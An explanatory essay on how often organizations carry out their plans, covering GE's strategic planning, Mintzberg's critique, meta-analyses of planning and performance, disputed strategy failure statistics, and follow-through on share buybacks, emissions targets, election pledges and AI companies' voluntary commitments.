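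*Business Week* described one result in its 1984 article *The New Breed of Strategic Planner*. GE's planners saw that American families and houses were getting smaller, and concluded that the company should make smaller appliances. They had too little contact with builders and customers to learn that kitchens were not shrinking, and that working women wanted large refrigerators so they could shop less often. GE spent a good deal of time designing small appliances before it found out. The fault lay in the plan, since the designers did what it called for.

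According to the same article, Welch cut the corporate planning group from 58 people to 33, and dozens of planners in the operating businesses were also cut. Mintzberg recounts in *Rethinking Strategic Planning Part I* (1994) that the head of the appliance business spoke vehemently of taking that business back from "an isolated bureaucracy".

Under the system, GE's annual profits rose from about $530 million in 1972 to about $1.5 billion in 1980, faster than prices, which roughly doubled. Those figures don't show how much of what the 43 units did had been in their plans.

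Welch also had a stated strategy, but it was much shorter. GE would fix, sell or close any business that was not first or second in its market. GE acted on this umbrella strategy. During the 1980s it sold more than 200 businesses, which had brought in about a quarter of its 1980 sales. The rule would have helped an outsider guess which businesses were at risk, but not always. In 1984 GE sold its housewares business, even though it was a leader in the American market for irons and toasters.

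### Planning in the United States government

Robert McNamara introduced a similar system, called planning-programming-budgeting, at the Defense Department in 1961. Earlier budgets had divided spending among the armed services and then by type, such as pay or equipment. McNamara's staff regrouped it by purpose, so officials could compare, for example, what the Air Force's bombers and the Navy's missile submarines each added to nuclear deterrence for their cost. The staff also projected each programme's costs several years ahead and based the annual budget on those projections. President Johnson told most civilian agencies to adopt the system in 1965, and the Nixon administration dropped the requirement in 1971.

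The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, whom Mintzberg quotes, concluded that the system had "failed everywhere and at all times". One difficulty was that Congress still voted money by agency and by established account, so an agency could have a good plan for a programme but not control the funds to carry it out.

Wildavsky's verdict is too sweeping, because the Defense Department never gave up the system. It was still using a descendant of it in 2024, when a commission set up by Congress recommended replacing it. The department may have kept the system out of habit, but sixty years of use suggests that it worked at least some of the time.

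### Why did planners think planning failed?

George Steiner, a prolific writer on planning, surveyed several hundred mostly large companies and listed the ten main pitfalls of planning. Most concerned managers. Chief executives assumed they could delegate planning to a planner, or were too absorbed in current problems to spend time on it. Companies failed to involve operating managers in planning or to judge them against the plan. Other planning writers agreed that the problems were human and administrative, and that the methods were rarely at fault.

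One of Steiner's pitfalls was that top managers kept making intuitive decisions that conflicted with the formal plan, and having a planning department evidently did not stop them. We can't tell from the survey how often this happened, because it collected opinions about what goes wrong instead of comparing plans with actions.

Mintzberg replied that no management technique had ever had more support from top management than strategic planning. He thought planners themselves had discouraged managers' commitment. Steiner had written that a company run by intuitive geniuses would need no formal planning, but that few companies were so lucky. Peter Lorange, another leading writer on planning, thought chief executives should design the planning process but typically not get deeply involved in it. Managers who had been told that their intuition was unreliable and their involvement unnecessary had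 little reason to feel bound by the resulting plans.

This is a good point, but planners also found fault with their own systems. Steiner's list includes making the system so formal that it loses flexibility and restrains creativity, which is close to Mintzberg's own complaint.

### Mintzberg's three fallacies

Mintzberg traced the failure of strategic planning to three mistaken beliefs. One, which he called the *fallacy of predetermination*, was that an organization can foresee conditions well enough to fix its course in advance. Ansoff had defined a firm's planning horizon as the period over which it could forecast to within about 20%. Mintzberg found this extraordinary, and asked how anyone could know in advance how long forecasts would stay that accurate.

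Firms can check old forecasts against what happened, but a good record can mislead. Americans' use of electricity roughly doubled between 1963 and 1973. A forecaster who predicted that correctly and then expected another doubling by 1983 would have been about 60% too high, because consumption grew by only about a quarter. Such an error was expensive for GE, which sold generating equipment to power companies. The forecasting researchers Robin Hogarth and Spiros Makridakis concluded that forecasts two or more years ahead are, in general, notoriously inaccurate.

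The *fallacy of detachment* is the belief that managers can make strategy from reports, without being involved in daily operations. Mintzberg argued that formal reports arrive late, leave out whatever is hard to count, and lose important details in averages. GE's appliance planners, for example, had correct figures on family size but couldn't learn from them what people wanted from a refrigerator.

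Finally, the *fallacy of formalization* is the belief that a series of steps can produce a new strategy. Mintzberg pointed out that none of the connected boxes in planning diagrams shows how anyone comes up with the idea. A plan assembled from existing units also tends to extend what those units already do. Plans for light bulbs or turbines were unlikely to suggest GE's largest purchase of the 1970s, the mining company Utah International. Mintzberg thought planning could only elaborate an existing strategy, so he proposed renaming it "strategic programming".

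Mintzberg's argument about formalization is partly true by definition. He defined planning as a formalized procedure for producing an integrated set of decisions, so he doesn't credit planning with a good idea that managers have in an open discussion and then write into the plan. His other two arguments rest on claims about forecasts and reports that can be checked.

Mintzberg thought formal plans were too binding, which was almost the opposite of Steiner's worry. The figures in a detailed plan depend on one another, so changing one means recalculating many others, and people resist making changes. Both men could be right about different people. A unit manager with a budget to meet may have had little freedom to depart from the plan, while the chief executive could ignore it.

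If Mintzberg is right, planning departments increased the share of plans that firms carried out, but they did so by writing plans that mostly continued what the firms were already doing. Such plans have little predictive value.

### Do firms that plan perform better?

Several studies have linked planning to better performance, although Mintzberg wrote in 1994 that many researchers had tried to prove that planning pays and had never succeeded. Boyd's earlier *Strategic Planning and Financial Performance* combined 29 samples covering 2,496 organizations and found modest positive correlations between planning and nine measures of performance. Miller and Cardinal (1994), in *Strategic Planning and Firm Performance*, combined 26 studies. They concluded that planning improves performance, and that earlier studies had disagreed mainly because they used different methods. Capon, Farley and Hulbert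 (1994) interviewed managers at 113 of the largest American manufacturers and also found a small positive relationship.

George, Walker and Monster (2019), in *Does Strategic Planning Improve Organizational Performance?*, searched 919 articles and found 31 with usable figures, which contained 87 correlations between planning and performance. The average correlation was 0.229, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. An organization that plans more than the typical one therefore has roughly a 57% chance of also performing better than the typical one, compared with 50% if planning and performance were unrelated.

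Executives expect a much stronger link between planning and financial performance. Rice University's *Executives wildly overestimate financial benefits of strategy planning, research finds* (2021) reports three surveys in which 136 executives guessed the correlation. Their average guesses ranged from 0.60 to 0.74, which would put the same chance between 70% and 77%.

Even 0.229 may be too high, because journals prefer to publish studies that find an effect. One of the two tests George and colleagues ran for this bias was strongly positive. *Thirty-five years of strategic planning and firm performance research*, which covered 39 studies and 5,223 firms, found an average of 0.257, which fell to 0.109 after a correction for unpublished results. An average of 0.109 would lower the 57% to 53%.

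The correlation also depends on who supplies the information. In most of the studies that George and colleagues collected, the same survey measured both planning and performance, so a halo effect may have inflated the correlation. The table gives the correlations their statistical model implies for formal planning in private American firms.

| Measure of performance | Same survey for planning and performance | Separate sources |
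|---|---|---|
| Achieving goals | 0.42 | 0.25 |
| Financial results | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| Efficiency | 0.06 | −0.10 |

These are rough estimates, and the difference between goals and financial results could be due to chance. The drop when researchers use separate sources is harder to attribute to chance. But Boyd thought that crude measures of planning had hidden part of the true relationship, because random errors make correlations look weaker.

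The correlation also varies widely around the average. The spread that George and colleagues report implies that the true correlation in a new setting could be anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.5, and would be negative in about one setting in ten.

The largest of these reviews, *Meta-analysis of the corporate planning–organizational performance relationship* (2022), analysed 183 samples and found that the relationship had been stable over time. It was stronger in larger firms, in manufacturing and, surprisingly, in uncertain environments. The last of these favours Ansoff over Mintzberg and conflicts with Fredrickson's results from the sawmill and paint industries. But the effects varied with how researchers measured planning and performance, so this finding is still tentative.

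### Why better performance doesn't mean firms followed their plans

The studies behind these averages measured how formally an organization planned and how well it performed, but not whether it carried out the plan. A firm that wrote an elaborate plan, ignored it and performed well would therefore count as evidence that planning improves performance.

Planning could well help a firm that then departs from its plan. Suppose the bakery chain's directors have to estimate, for next year's plan, what selling frozen dough will cost. The estimate prompts someone to track the actual costs during the trial, and the directors learn early that delivery will cost more than the dough earns. They abandon the product, so planning has raised the chain's profits while lowering its follow-through rate.

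Good performance may also lead to planning, because a profitable company can afford a planning staff and a struggling one may lay off its planners. Competent managers may plan carefully and run a good business without either causing the other.

The link with achieving goals seems closer to the question but doesn't settle it, because an organization can reach a goal by a route it never planned, as the unit with the electric motor did, or set goals that are easy to reach. To find out whether planning departments made firms follow their plans more closely, a researcher would have to compare each plan with what the firm did next, in firms with and without such departments. The two groups' plans would need to be about equally detailed, because a vague plan is easier to keep.

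### The oil companies

Swings in the price of oil severely tested formal planning at oil companies. The price quadrupled in 1973 and 1974, more than doubled again by 1980 and then fell by more than half in early 1986. In *Strategic Planning in a Turbulent Environment* (2003), Robert Grant studied the planning systems of eight of the largest oil companies, including Exxon, Shell and BP.

All eight still planned, and their yearly cycle resembled GE's in 1975. Head office issued guidelines, the businesses drafted plans, and the two sides discussed them and turned them into budgets and performance targets. But the companies had cut their central planning staffs and shortened their horizons, often from ten years or more to five or fewer. Business managers had taken over most of the work. Mintzberg had written in *Rethinking Strategic Planning Part II* that this shift was the one lesson planners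 had accepted from their difficulties.

The companies had also largely given up forecasting the oil price. Most picked a price for everyone to use in their calculations and tested what would happen at other prices, while Shell wrote several detailed scenarios. The plans listed fewer specific actions and more financial targets, such as a return on capital.

Grant found that many important strategic decisions arose outside the planning cycle and entered the plan afterwards. The cycle was useful mainly because it gave managers a regular occasion to explain and coordinate their strategies and to agree on the results that head office would hold them to. He called this "planned emergence", which is close to what Mintzberg and Waters had called umbrella and process strategies.

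Eight oil companies can't represent business in general. Oil fields and refineries take years to build and operate for decades, so an oil company has to plan its investments whether or not its managers value planning. Grant also relied heavily on interviews with planners and managers, who may have overrated a process they took part in. Still, his study shows that large firms can keep a formal planning system without expecting it to determine their actions in advance. An outsider who read one of these plans could probably have forecast the company's capital spending better than its next acquisition.

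### Did planning decline?

Strategic planning is still widespread. Mintzberg wrote in 1994 that it had lost its high standing, but that is true of large central staffs and long forecasts, not of planning itself. According to Rice University, executives at 88% of large companies engage in strategy planning. George and colleagues cite surveys that consistently rank it among the world's five most popular management approaches. From the 1980s onwards it also spread through the public sector, including to Norwegian municipalities and American transit agencies. American law again requires federal agencies to publish strategic plans.

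However, the 88% covers activities as broad as setting goals, assigning resources, choosing major initiatives and adjusting budgets, and it's hard to see how a large company could avoid doing all of these. Wildavsky made the same objection in the title of a 1973 article, *If Planning Is Everything, Maybe It's Nothing*.

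## Do most strategies really fail in execution?

Consultants, textbooks and business magazines often say that 50 to 90% of strategies fail, mostly because organizations carry them out badly. An outsider who reads a company's new strategy can't conclude from this that most of it will never happen, because a strategy can also "fail" when the company does everything it planned and loses money. Cândido and Santos (2015), in *Strategy implementation*, looked for the evidence behind the claim and concluded that nobody knows the true rate.

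### Looking for the studies

Carlos Cândido and Sérgio Santos, of the University of Algarve in Portugal, searched a large database of scholarly journals for articles on the success, failure or implementation of strategies. They read those that might contain a failure rate and followed up their references. Consultancies publish many of the estimates, so Cândido and Santos also searched Google, the consultancies' websites and several national library catalogues. When they still could not find a study, they wrote to the company that had produced it or to people who had quoted it. They sent more than 45 emails and obtained almost nothing.

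Some of the missing studies are among the most quoted. A 1992 survey of British firms by the consultancy A.T. Kearney is often cited for the claim that 80% of total quality management programmes fail. (These programmes try to involve everyone in an organization in improving quality.) Cândido and Santos could not find a copy of the survey.

The published failure rates for strategy in general ran from 28 to 90%. The table of these rates also includes a British survey with lower figures, in which 8% of managers thought recent changes had widely damaged their organization and 22% disagreed that the changes had been broadly beneficial. These are percentages of managers, so they can't be converted into a failure rate for the changes. For particular kinds of strategy, such as mergers or quality programmes, the rates ran from 7% to about 90%.

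Cândido and Santos counted a strategy as a failure if the organization never implemented it or implemented it with poor results. Their definition therefore combines follow-through with success. Some of the studies they collected measured neither. For example, one failure rate, 34%, is the share of organizations that reported below-average execution, and some organizations would be below average even if every strategy succeeded.

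### Ninety per cent

The 90% figure usually traces back to Walter Kiechel, a writer at *Fortune* magazine, and his December 1982 article "Corporate Strategists Under Fire". Randall (1984), in *Sniping at strategic planning*, reports that Kiechel had been questioning theorists and executives about strategy for five years when the journal *Planning Review* invited him to interview himself. Kiechel also talked to many consultants. But Cândido and Santos found no explanation of how he arrived at 90%, so the figure is at best an impression he formed from these conversations.

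The wording of the claim also varied. *The rational model has led us astray* (Peters, 1982) quotes a *Fortune* article as saying that 90% of all strategies "fail to get implemented". *The corporate culture vultures* (Uttal, 1983), itself a *Fortune* article, reports consultants' view that at best one company in ten can carry out a complex new strategy. The second claim is much weaker. If nine companies in ten can't carry out a complex new strategy but do carry out their simpler ones, most strategies may well succeed.

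Some consultants also sold services meant to fix poor execution. Uttal describes a firm in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that offered chief executives a six-step programme for implementing strategy, for fees of up to $1 million a year.

Another 90% figure comes from Gray and Judson, two partners in a consultancy. In 1986 Gray published a survey of 300 executives and planners, 87% of whom were unhappy with their planning systems. Judson later rounded this up and quoted it as a failure rate of about 90%. Cândido and Santos pointed out that only 59% of the unhappy respondents blamed implementation, which is 0.87 × 0.59, or 51%, of all respondents. Even that figure measures discontent with planning, and is weak evidence of how many plans the companies carried out.

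By 2011 the statistic that nine out of ten strategies fail had "gone viral", according to *Who murdered strategy?* (Speculand, 2011), an article by a consultant that also offers advice on execution. The business-book chapter *Strategy Development, Alignment, and Execution* credits the statistic to Robert Kaplan and David Norton, who invented the balanced scorecard, a set of measures that managers use to track whether they are achieving their strategy.

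### Seventy per cent

Kaplan and Norton helped to spread a second figure by misreading it as a failure rate. In a 1999 *Fortune* article about chief executives who had failed, Ram Charan and Geoffrey Colvin estimated that the real problem in 70% of cases was bad execution, not bad strategy. They drew on several dozen failures they had observed over the years and on 38 telephone interviews. Kaplan and Norton's *Building a strategy focused organization*, published in Ivey Business Journal, quotes this estimate correctly, but the next sentence refers to "reported failure rates in the 70- to 90-percent range".

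Charan and Colvin estimated the share of failures caused by bad execution, a share that could be the same at almost any failure rate. If 20 strategies out of 100 failed, 14 of them through bad execution, their figure would be 70%. It would also be 70% if 80 failed, 56 of them through bad execution.

A separate 70% failure rate is quoted for programmes of organizational change, such as reorganizations. *Do 70 per cent of all organizational change initiatives really fail?* (Hughes, 2011) examined five publications that stated this figure and found no valid and reliable evidence for it. The StrategyU blog article *Do 70% of change initiatives really fail?* lists them as a book by Michael Hammer and James Champy, and articles by John Kotter, by Michael Beer and Nitin Nohria, and from the consultancies Bain and McKinsey. Hammer and Champy described their own estimate as unscientific. Beer and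 Nohria later called the 70% a "brutal fact" but cited no research.

Two issues before Hughes's article, the same journal had published Burnes and Jackson's *Success and failure in organizational change* (2011), which states that there is substantial evidence for the 70% failure rate. Ten years after Hughes's article, the editors of a special issue of *Human Relations* cited Hughes himself when they wrote that most change initiatives fail in some way. Hughes recounts in *Reflections* (2022) that he asked for a correction and the journal refused, on the grounds that an article can have several interpretations.

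Hughes thinks the story of failure caught on because it discredited managers and so made room for "leaders" who would do better. He may be right, but there are simpler explanations, such as that writers repeat a precise and alarming number because it makes a good opening sentence. He does not argue that most change succeeds. Without the missing evidence, the failure rate is unknown and could still be high.

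### Mintzberg's 10 to 30%

Textbooks such as *Intended and Realized Strategies* say that Mintzberg thought organizations realize only 10 to 30% of their intended strategy, but they give no source for the number. The nearest citations include his 1978 article and his 1985 article with Waters, which define intended and realized strategy but don't estimate how much intended strategy is realized. The textbooks share almost the same passage word for word and cite Robert Grant's *Contemporary Strategy Analysis*, so the sentence may have spread from there.

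The lower end of the range may come from Kiechel, whose estimate that 90% of strategies fail, leaving 10% realized, was repeated in Mintzberg's 1994 book. This origin is a guess, and it doesn't explain the 30% at the upper end. The range isn't useful as an estimate unless someone finds a calculation behind it.

### How one project can have four failure rates

Better research would not produce a single failure rate either, because the rate depends on what counts as failure. Suppose a company plans to open 20 gyms within two years. It opens ten on time and six late, and never opens the other four. In their first full year, two of the ten gyms that opened on time make a profit. Four of the six late ones do, perhaps because the company had waited for better sites for them.

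| What counts as failure | Gyms that failed | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Not opened | 4 | 20% |
| Not opened, or opened late | 10 | 50% |
| Not opened, or opened but not profitable | 14 | 70% |
| Any of these | 18 | 90% |

This company opened 80% of the gyms it planned, but someone who heard that 90% of the project had failed might conclude that it rarely opens the gyms it plans.

Failure rates in real studies vary as much. Christopher Voss followed 14 firms that were introducing advanced manufacturing technology. All 14 got it to work, 12 became more productive, eight gained other benefits such as better quality, and two became more competitive. The failure rate was therefore anywhere from 0% to 86%, depending on which result counts as success, and Cândido and Santos put the 86% in their table. In a 2008 IBM survey of 1,532 people who worked on change projects, 59% of projects missed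 at least one of their goals for time, budget and quality, but only 15% missed all of them or were stopped by management.

The reported failure rate also depends on which organizations researchers survey. In an earlier article, *Is TQM more difficult to implement than other transformational strategies?* (2011), Cândido and Santos found published failure rates from 7% to 80% for quality programmes alone. The 7% came from a survey of Irish companies that had such a programme at the time, which left out companies that had already abandoned theirs. Another study followed 109 firms in Northern Ireland for five years, counted discontinued programmes as failures, and found a failure rate of 41%.

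### Decisions that did not last

Paul Nutt, an American management scholar, did some of the most useful work on follow-through, because he looked at what happened to particular plans. In a study published in 1987, he examined 68 planning projects in hospitals and other non-profit organizations in the United States and Canada. He interviewed executives, read the documents and wrote an account of each project for the people involved to check. He dropped any case in which he could not reconcile their memories, the documents and his account. The organizations had abandoned, rejected or shelved 30% of the projects.

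Nutt warned that organizations that volunteer for such a study probably offer projects they are proud of, which would make 30% too low. Dropping disputed cases may have had the same effect, since people are more likely to disagree about a project that went wrong. On the other hand, an organization that rejects a proposal has not failed to carry out its strategy, because it never adopted the proposal.

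*Surprising but true* (Nutt, 1999) reported on 356 decisions by managers in companies, public agencies and non-profit organizations. The decisions ranged from mergers and new products to the maintenance schedule of a blast furnace, and many were too small to count as strategies. Nutt judged each decision mainly by whether the organization used it, and checked again over two years. For example, Nutt counted a merger as a success if the companies completed it, and a new information system as a failure if people kept using the old one.

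His headline was that half of all decisions fail. This depends on how one treats decisions that survived only in part. Nutt gives results for four ways in which managers set the direction of a decision:

| How managers began | Share of decisions | Sustained for two years | In full use after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a ready-made idea | 37% | 56% | 42% |
| By analysing a problem | 26% | 55% | 44% |
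| By setting an objective | 30% | 70% | 58% |
| By first showing others why change was needed | 7% | 96% | 92% |

Weighting each row by its share of the decisions shows that about 63% of decisions were sustained and 51% were in full use. The failure rate was therefore about 49% if only full use counts as success, and about 37% if partial use also counts.

Nutt blamed most of the failures on managers' methods, especially their habit of seizing on the first idea. In one of his examples, an air-conditioner maker agreed to develop a solar heat pump during an energy crisis. It spent eight years on one component, never found a suitable material for it, and gave up when energy became cheaper. As Nutt says, the chief executive might have done better to consider other designs. But a suitable material may not have existed. Managers may also try to win people over mainly when they already expect to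 succeed, and the row of the table with the best results covers only about 25 decisions.

Nutt counted the heat pump as a failure because the company never had a working product to sell. Most people who ask whether strategies fail in execution are thinking of plans that were ready to carry out, and his averages may understate how often those plans are followed through.

His measure also doesn't account for whether a decision was good, so a merger that the companies complete and then regret counts as a success. In 2003, the economist Paul Pautler reviewed 13 consultancy studies of mergers and found that 45 to 70% of mergers had failed to raise shareholder value.

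### Falling short of the plan's profits

Michael Mankins and Richard Steele, of the consultancy Marakon Associates, measured failure by financial results. In 2004, Marakon and the Economist Intelligence Unit asked senior executives at 197 companies with sales above $500 million how much of the financial performance in their strategic plans they had achieved. Cândido and Santos derived a failure rate of 33% from this survey by counting the companies that achieved less than half of their planned performance. They chose the 50% threshold themselves for their table.

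The failure rate depends heavily on the threshold. Suppose ten companies achieve 30, 40, 45, 55, 60, 70, 75, 80, 95 and 105% of their planned profits. Three of them earn less than half of what they planned, so the failure rate by this standard is 30%. If any shortfall counted as failure, the rate would be 90%.

A company can carry out its whole plan and still miss its profit target, because managers often promise too much to get their plans approved. The survey is therefore better evidence that large companies forecast too much profit than that they fail to carry out their strategies. It also relied on what executives said about their own companies, which faulty memory and self-interest can distort.

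### Are companies getting better at it?

There is no good evidence that failure rates have risen or fallen since the 1980s. Cândido and Santos thought they had fallen, and suggested that research, business education and experience had helped. A straight line through the 15 general studies in their table does fall, by about 8 percentage points a decade (taking the midpoint where a study has two rates). But the line starts with Kiechel's 90% and includes Charan and Colvin's 70%, which measured something else. Without these two and the two rates whose original studies nobody could find, and with 51% for Gray and Judson, the line through the remaining 11 rises slightly.

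They also suspected consultancies of exaggerating failure to attract clients. The seven general failure rates from consultancies average about 56%, compared with 36% for the six from academics, the Economist Intelligence Unit and a professional association. The gap is consistent with exaggeration, but the consultancies also asked different questions. For example, McKinsey reported rates of 28% for strategic plans in 2006 and 67% for company transformations in 2008.

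### Which figures are usable?

Nutt's results are the best of these for predicting whether an organization will do what its managers have decided. A reasonable starting estimate is that a decision has a 50 to 60% chance of lasting two years, and a somewhat better chance if the organization already has a workable plan. Even a 50% chance is informative, as with the retailers' foreign shops, because few hospitals would start a helicopter service, one of the decisions on Nutt's list, unless their managers had decided to. Mankins and Steele's survey is usable as a warning about profit targets. The 90% figure, both versions of the 70% figure and the 10 to 30% attributed to Mintzberg are not usable.

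More recent work has improved the methods of measurement more than the estimates. Mirabeau and colleagues (2018) describe a way to track intended, realized, unrealized, emergent and "ephemeral" strategy in a single study. Ephemeral strategy consists of initiatives that begin without a plan and fade before they become a lasting pattern. Researchers who used this method on enough organizations could estimate both the follow-through rate and the planned share. Nutt's studies can't be used to estimate the planned share, because he started from decisions and did not record what the organizations did without one. Researchers can also compare companies' public announcements with records of what they later did, which avoids asking executives.

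## How much of what organizations announce do they carry out?

Researchers have compared announced share repurchases, climate targets, election pledges and AI companies' safety commitments with later records. On average, the organizations carried out between half and four-fifths of what they announced, although each study had its own rule for what counted as carrying out an announcement.

### Missed, revised and dropped plans

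Suppose the bakery chain announces that it will open 20 cafés by the end of next year. It *misses* the plan if it has opened only 12 by then and says so. It *openly revises* the plan if it announces in June that it now intends to open 12. It *silently drops* the plan if it stops mentioning the 20 cafés and never reports how many it opened.

These differences matter to anyone who relies on the plan. After an open revision, a supplier of coffee machines knows to expect 12 orders, but after a silent drop it may still expect 20. The differences also affect the follow-through rate. If the chain opens 12 cafés, it has carried out 60% of the original plan but 100% of the revised one. If the chain silently drops the plan, a researcher who looks only at reported outcomes won't count that plan at all.

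### Buying shares and building factories

A company can return money to its shareholders by buying its own shares on the stock exchange. It usually announces how many it intends to buy, but the announcement doesn't oblige it to buy any. Stephens and Weisbach (1998), in *Actual Share Reacquisitions in Open-Market Repurchase Programs*, followed 450 American programmes from 1981 to 1990. Within three years, the companies had bought on average 74 to 82% of the shares they had announced. The figure is an estimated range because American companies did not then have to report their purchases in detail.

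Companies vary widely around the average. Choubdaran Varnosfaderani, in a thesis at the London School of Economics, notes that some buy no shares while others complete their programmes quickly. Stephens and Weisbach found that companies bought more after their share price had done badly and when they had more cash coming in. Both are sensible reasons to depart from the announced number, and they suggest that many managers treat a programme as permission to buy rather than a plan.

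*Repurchases, Reputation, and Returns* (Bonaimé, 2012) found that companies that had completed more of their earlier share repurchase programmes tended to complete more of the current one. Their share prices also responded better to the announcement, so investors seem to give less weight to announcements from companies with poor records.

Companies' plans for spending on buildings and equipment also predict what they spend, at least in total. In *Expectations and Investment*, Gennaioli, Ma and Shleifer (2016) used a quarterly survey that asks the finance chiefs of American companies how much their capital spending will grow over the next 12 months. Between 1998 and 2012, planned growth had a correlation of 0.78 with actual growth. *Capital Budgeting, Uncertainty, and Misallocation* (2021) also reports that planned spending strongly predicts actual spending, although companies partly adjust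 their plans to new events.

A correlation of 0.78 doesn't mean that firms carried out 78% of what they announced, because a firm that always carried out half would have a perfect correlation. The actual figures also covered business investment in the whole country, so one company's cancelled factory could offset another's unplanned one. Individual companies' investment is much harder to forecast. Finance chiefs' earnings expectations explained 38% of the variation in national investment growth but only about 4% in individual companies' investment growth.

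The survey answers were also private. In *ChatGPT and Corporate Policies*, Jha, Qian and colleagues (2023) instead studied transcripts of the public conference calls in which managers discuss quarterly results with investors. They took 74,429 calls held by 3,863 companies between 2006 and 2020 and used ChatGPT to judge whether each company expected to raise or cut its capital spending. They then tested whether adding this score improved a forecast of the company's capital spending based on its past spending, cash flow, stock-market valuation and other characteristics.

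The score improved forecasts of spending up to nine quarters ahead, but only slightly. When the score was one standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) higher, spending in the next quarter was 0.055 standard deviations higher, so the score accounted for at most 0.3% of the variation in that quarter's spending. It was still about two-thirds as strong a predictor as stock-market valuation, which economists have long used to forecast spending.

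ChatGPT's training data might have included what the companies went on to spend. To check whether this affected the results, Jha and colleagues removed names and dates from the transcripts, and separately tested calls from after the training data ended. The main results held in both tests. But a single score for a call of about 8,000 words is crude, and an announcement of a particular factory may be much more informative.

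### Climate targets that disappeared

In *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025) studied 1,041 companies with targets for cutting greenhouse gas emissions by 2020. They used the companies' own annual reports to CDP, a non-profit that collects environmental data. They included only targets that ran for more than three years and covered most of the emissions from a company's operations or from the energy it bought.

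A target counted as achieved if the company reported reaching it. It counted as failed if the company was still reporting on it in 2021 but had not reached it, and as disappeared if the company had stopped reporting on it before then without reaching it. By these rules, 633 companies (61%) achieved their targets, 88 (8%) failed, and 320 (31%) had targets that disappeared.

One of the targets that disappeared belonged to the Finnish airline Finnair. According to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025), Finnair's financial statements did not mention the target when 2020 arrived. The company had instead set new targets of roughly halving its emissions by 2025 and reaching net zero by 2045.

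Jiang and colleagues think some targets disappeared because companies expected to miss them and quietly removed them, while others were replaced with more ambitious ones. Of the disappeared targets whose results they could work out from disclosed emissions, 63% would have been missed. If that rate holds for all 320 disappeared targets, about 72% of the 1,041 companies reached their original target. Among only the companies that reported an outcome, the figure is 88%.

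Companies faced few consequences for missing their targets. They acknowledged the failure in only 26 of the 78 sustainability reports that the researchers found. The media covered just three of the 88 failures and none of the disappearances. The researchers found no significant fall in share prices or environmental ratings after a failure, though ratings had improved when companies first announced their targets.

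More recently, Net Zero Climate's *Net Zero Stocktake 2025* (2025) describes rollbacks of net-zero targets as the exception, despite political pressure. This is only mildly reassuring, since companies with 2020 targets could stop mentioning them without openly withdrawing them. Jones (2026), in *Emission Impossible*, reports that 84% of the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, disclosed a climate target in 2025, and that many of these targets are at risk.

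### Promises by parties and AI companies

The largest body of evidence concerns political parties. *The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges* (Thomson, Royed and colleagues, 2017) covers over 20,000 pledges from 57 election campaigns in 12 countries over several decades. A statement counted as a pledge only if someone could later check whether the party had done what it said. The researchers used laws, budgets and other records to judge whether each pledge was fulfilled fully, partly or not at all. When seven of them independently judged the same 40 pledges, pairs of them agreed on average 93% of the time.

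In the 2016 manuscript by Thomson and colleagues, which covers slightly fewer campaigns, parties that went on to govern fulfilled 59% of their 8,547 pledges at least partly. In Britain, where a single party governed with a majority throughout the sample, the figure was 86%. MIDEM's *Immigration Policy and Electoral Mandates* (2025) reports that French presidents fulfilled about 71% of their pledges on migration, an issue on which populists often accuse governments of breaking their word.

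The follow-through rate depends on when one checks. By April 2026, a year after Mark Carney's Liberals won the Canadian election, they had fulfilled 28 of their 440 promises, partly fulfilled 14 and broken 12, according to Université Laval's *Carney Polimeter* (2026). The rest were under way or pending. Counting partly fulfilled promises, the rate was about 10% of all promises, or 78% of those already settled. The 78% probably overstates the final rate, because a government can keep a promise in its first year but often doesn't definitely break one until its term ends.

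In 2023 and 2024, 16 AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House on safety, security and public trust. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched the companies' public documents for evidence up to the end of 2024. Scores averaged 53% and ranged from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI.

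Companies got no credit for actions they had not published evidence of. The average score was only 17% for guarding against the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Companies have good reason not to publish their security arrangements, so some may have done more than they got credit for.

The table brings these results together. Some of the studies did not separate missed plans from revised or dropped ones.

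| Announcement | Fulfilled | Missed | Openly revised | Silently dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share repurchases, 1981–1990 | 74–82% of shares | 18–26% of shares | Counted as missed | Counted as missed |
| Investment plans in a survey, 1998–2012 | No rate; correlation of 0.78 | No rate | No rate | No rate |
| Investment plans in conference calls, 2006–2020 | No rate; slightly better forecasts | No rate | No rate | No rate |
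| Emissions targets due in 2020 | 61% of companies | 8% | Some, counted as dropped | 31% |
| Governing parties' election pledges | 59%, at least partly | 41% | Not separated | Not separated |
| AI companies' commitments, to the end of 2024 | 53% of indicators | 47% without public evidence | Not separated | Not separated |

### Why do the rates differ?

The evidence is best for control over the result, because Thomson and colleagues used the same definitions to compare parties. Parties that governed alone fulfilled more of their pledges than parties in coalitions. Within a coalition, the odds of fulfilling a pledge were 85% higher for the prime minister's party, which would raise a 50% chance to 65%. But parties governing alone without a parliamentary majority did about as well as those with one, and holding the relevant ministry made no clear difference.

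Organizations can fall short of what they announce even when they control the outcome. A company can decide for itself how many of its own shares to buy, yet the companies that Stephens and Weisbach studied bought about a fifth fewer than they had announced.

It is less clear whether promises with early deadlines are more likely to be kept. Policy Options (2025), a Canadian magazine, compares Justin Trudeau's three governments. The first served a full term and kept 92% of its promises at least partly. The second called an early election after less than two years and kept 52%, and the third, which lasted nearly a full term, kept 76%. More time evidently helps a government finish what it promised. However, the first government also had a majority, the second faced the pandemic, and circumstances have more time to change before a later deadline. Separating these effects would require comparing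 similar promises with different deadlines.

Specific promises are easier to score but can be harder to keep in full, because every part has to happen. If a promise has five parts, each with an independent 90% chance of happening, all five will happen only 59% of the time. The Trudeau government, for example, promised to carry out a former judge's 48 recommendations on misconduct in the armed forces and fully implemented 17.

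When a promise is vague, an organization can appear to have kept it better than it has. Meta, for example, got credit for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organizations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Organizations do not necessarily miss targets because they set them too high. Jiang and colleagues found that more ambitious emissions targets were no more likely to fail than less ambitious ones.

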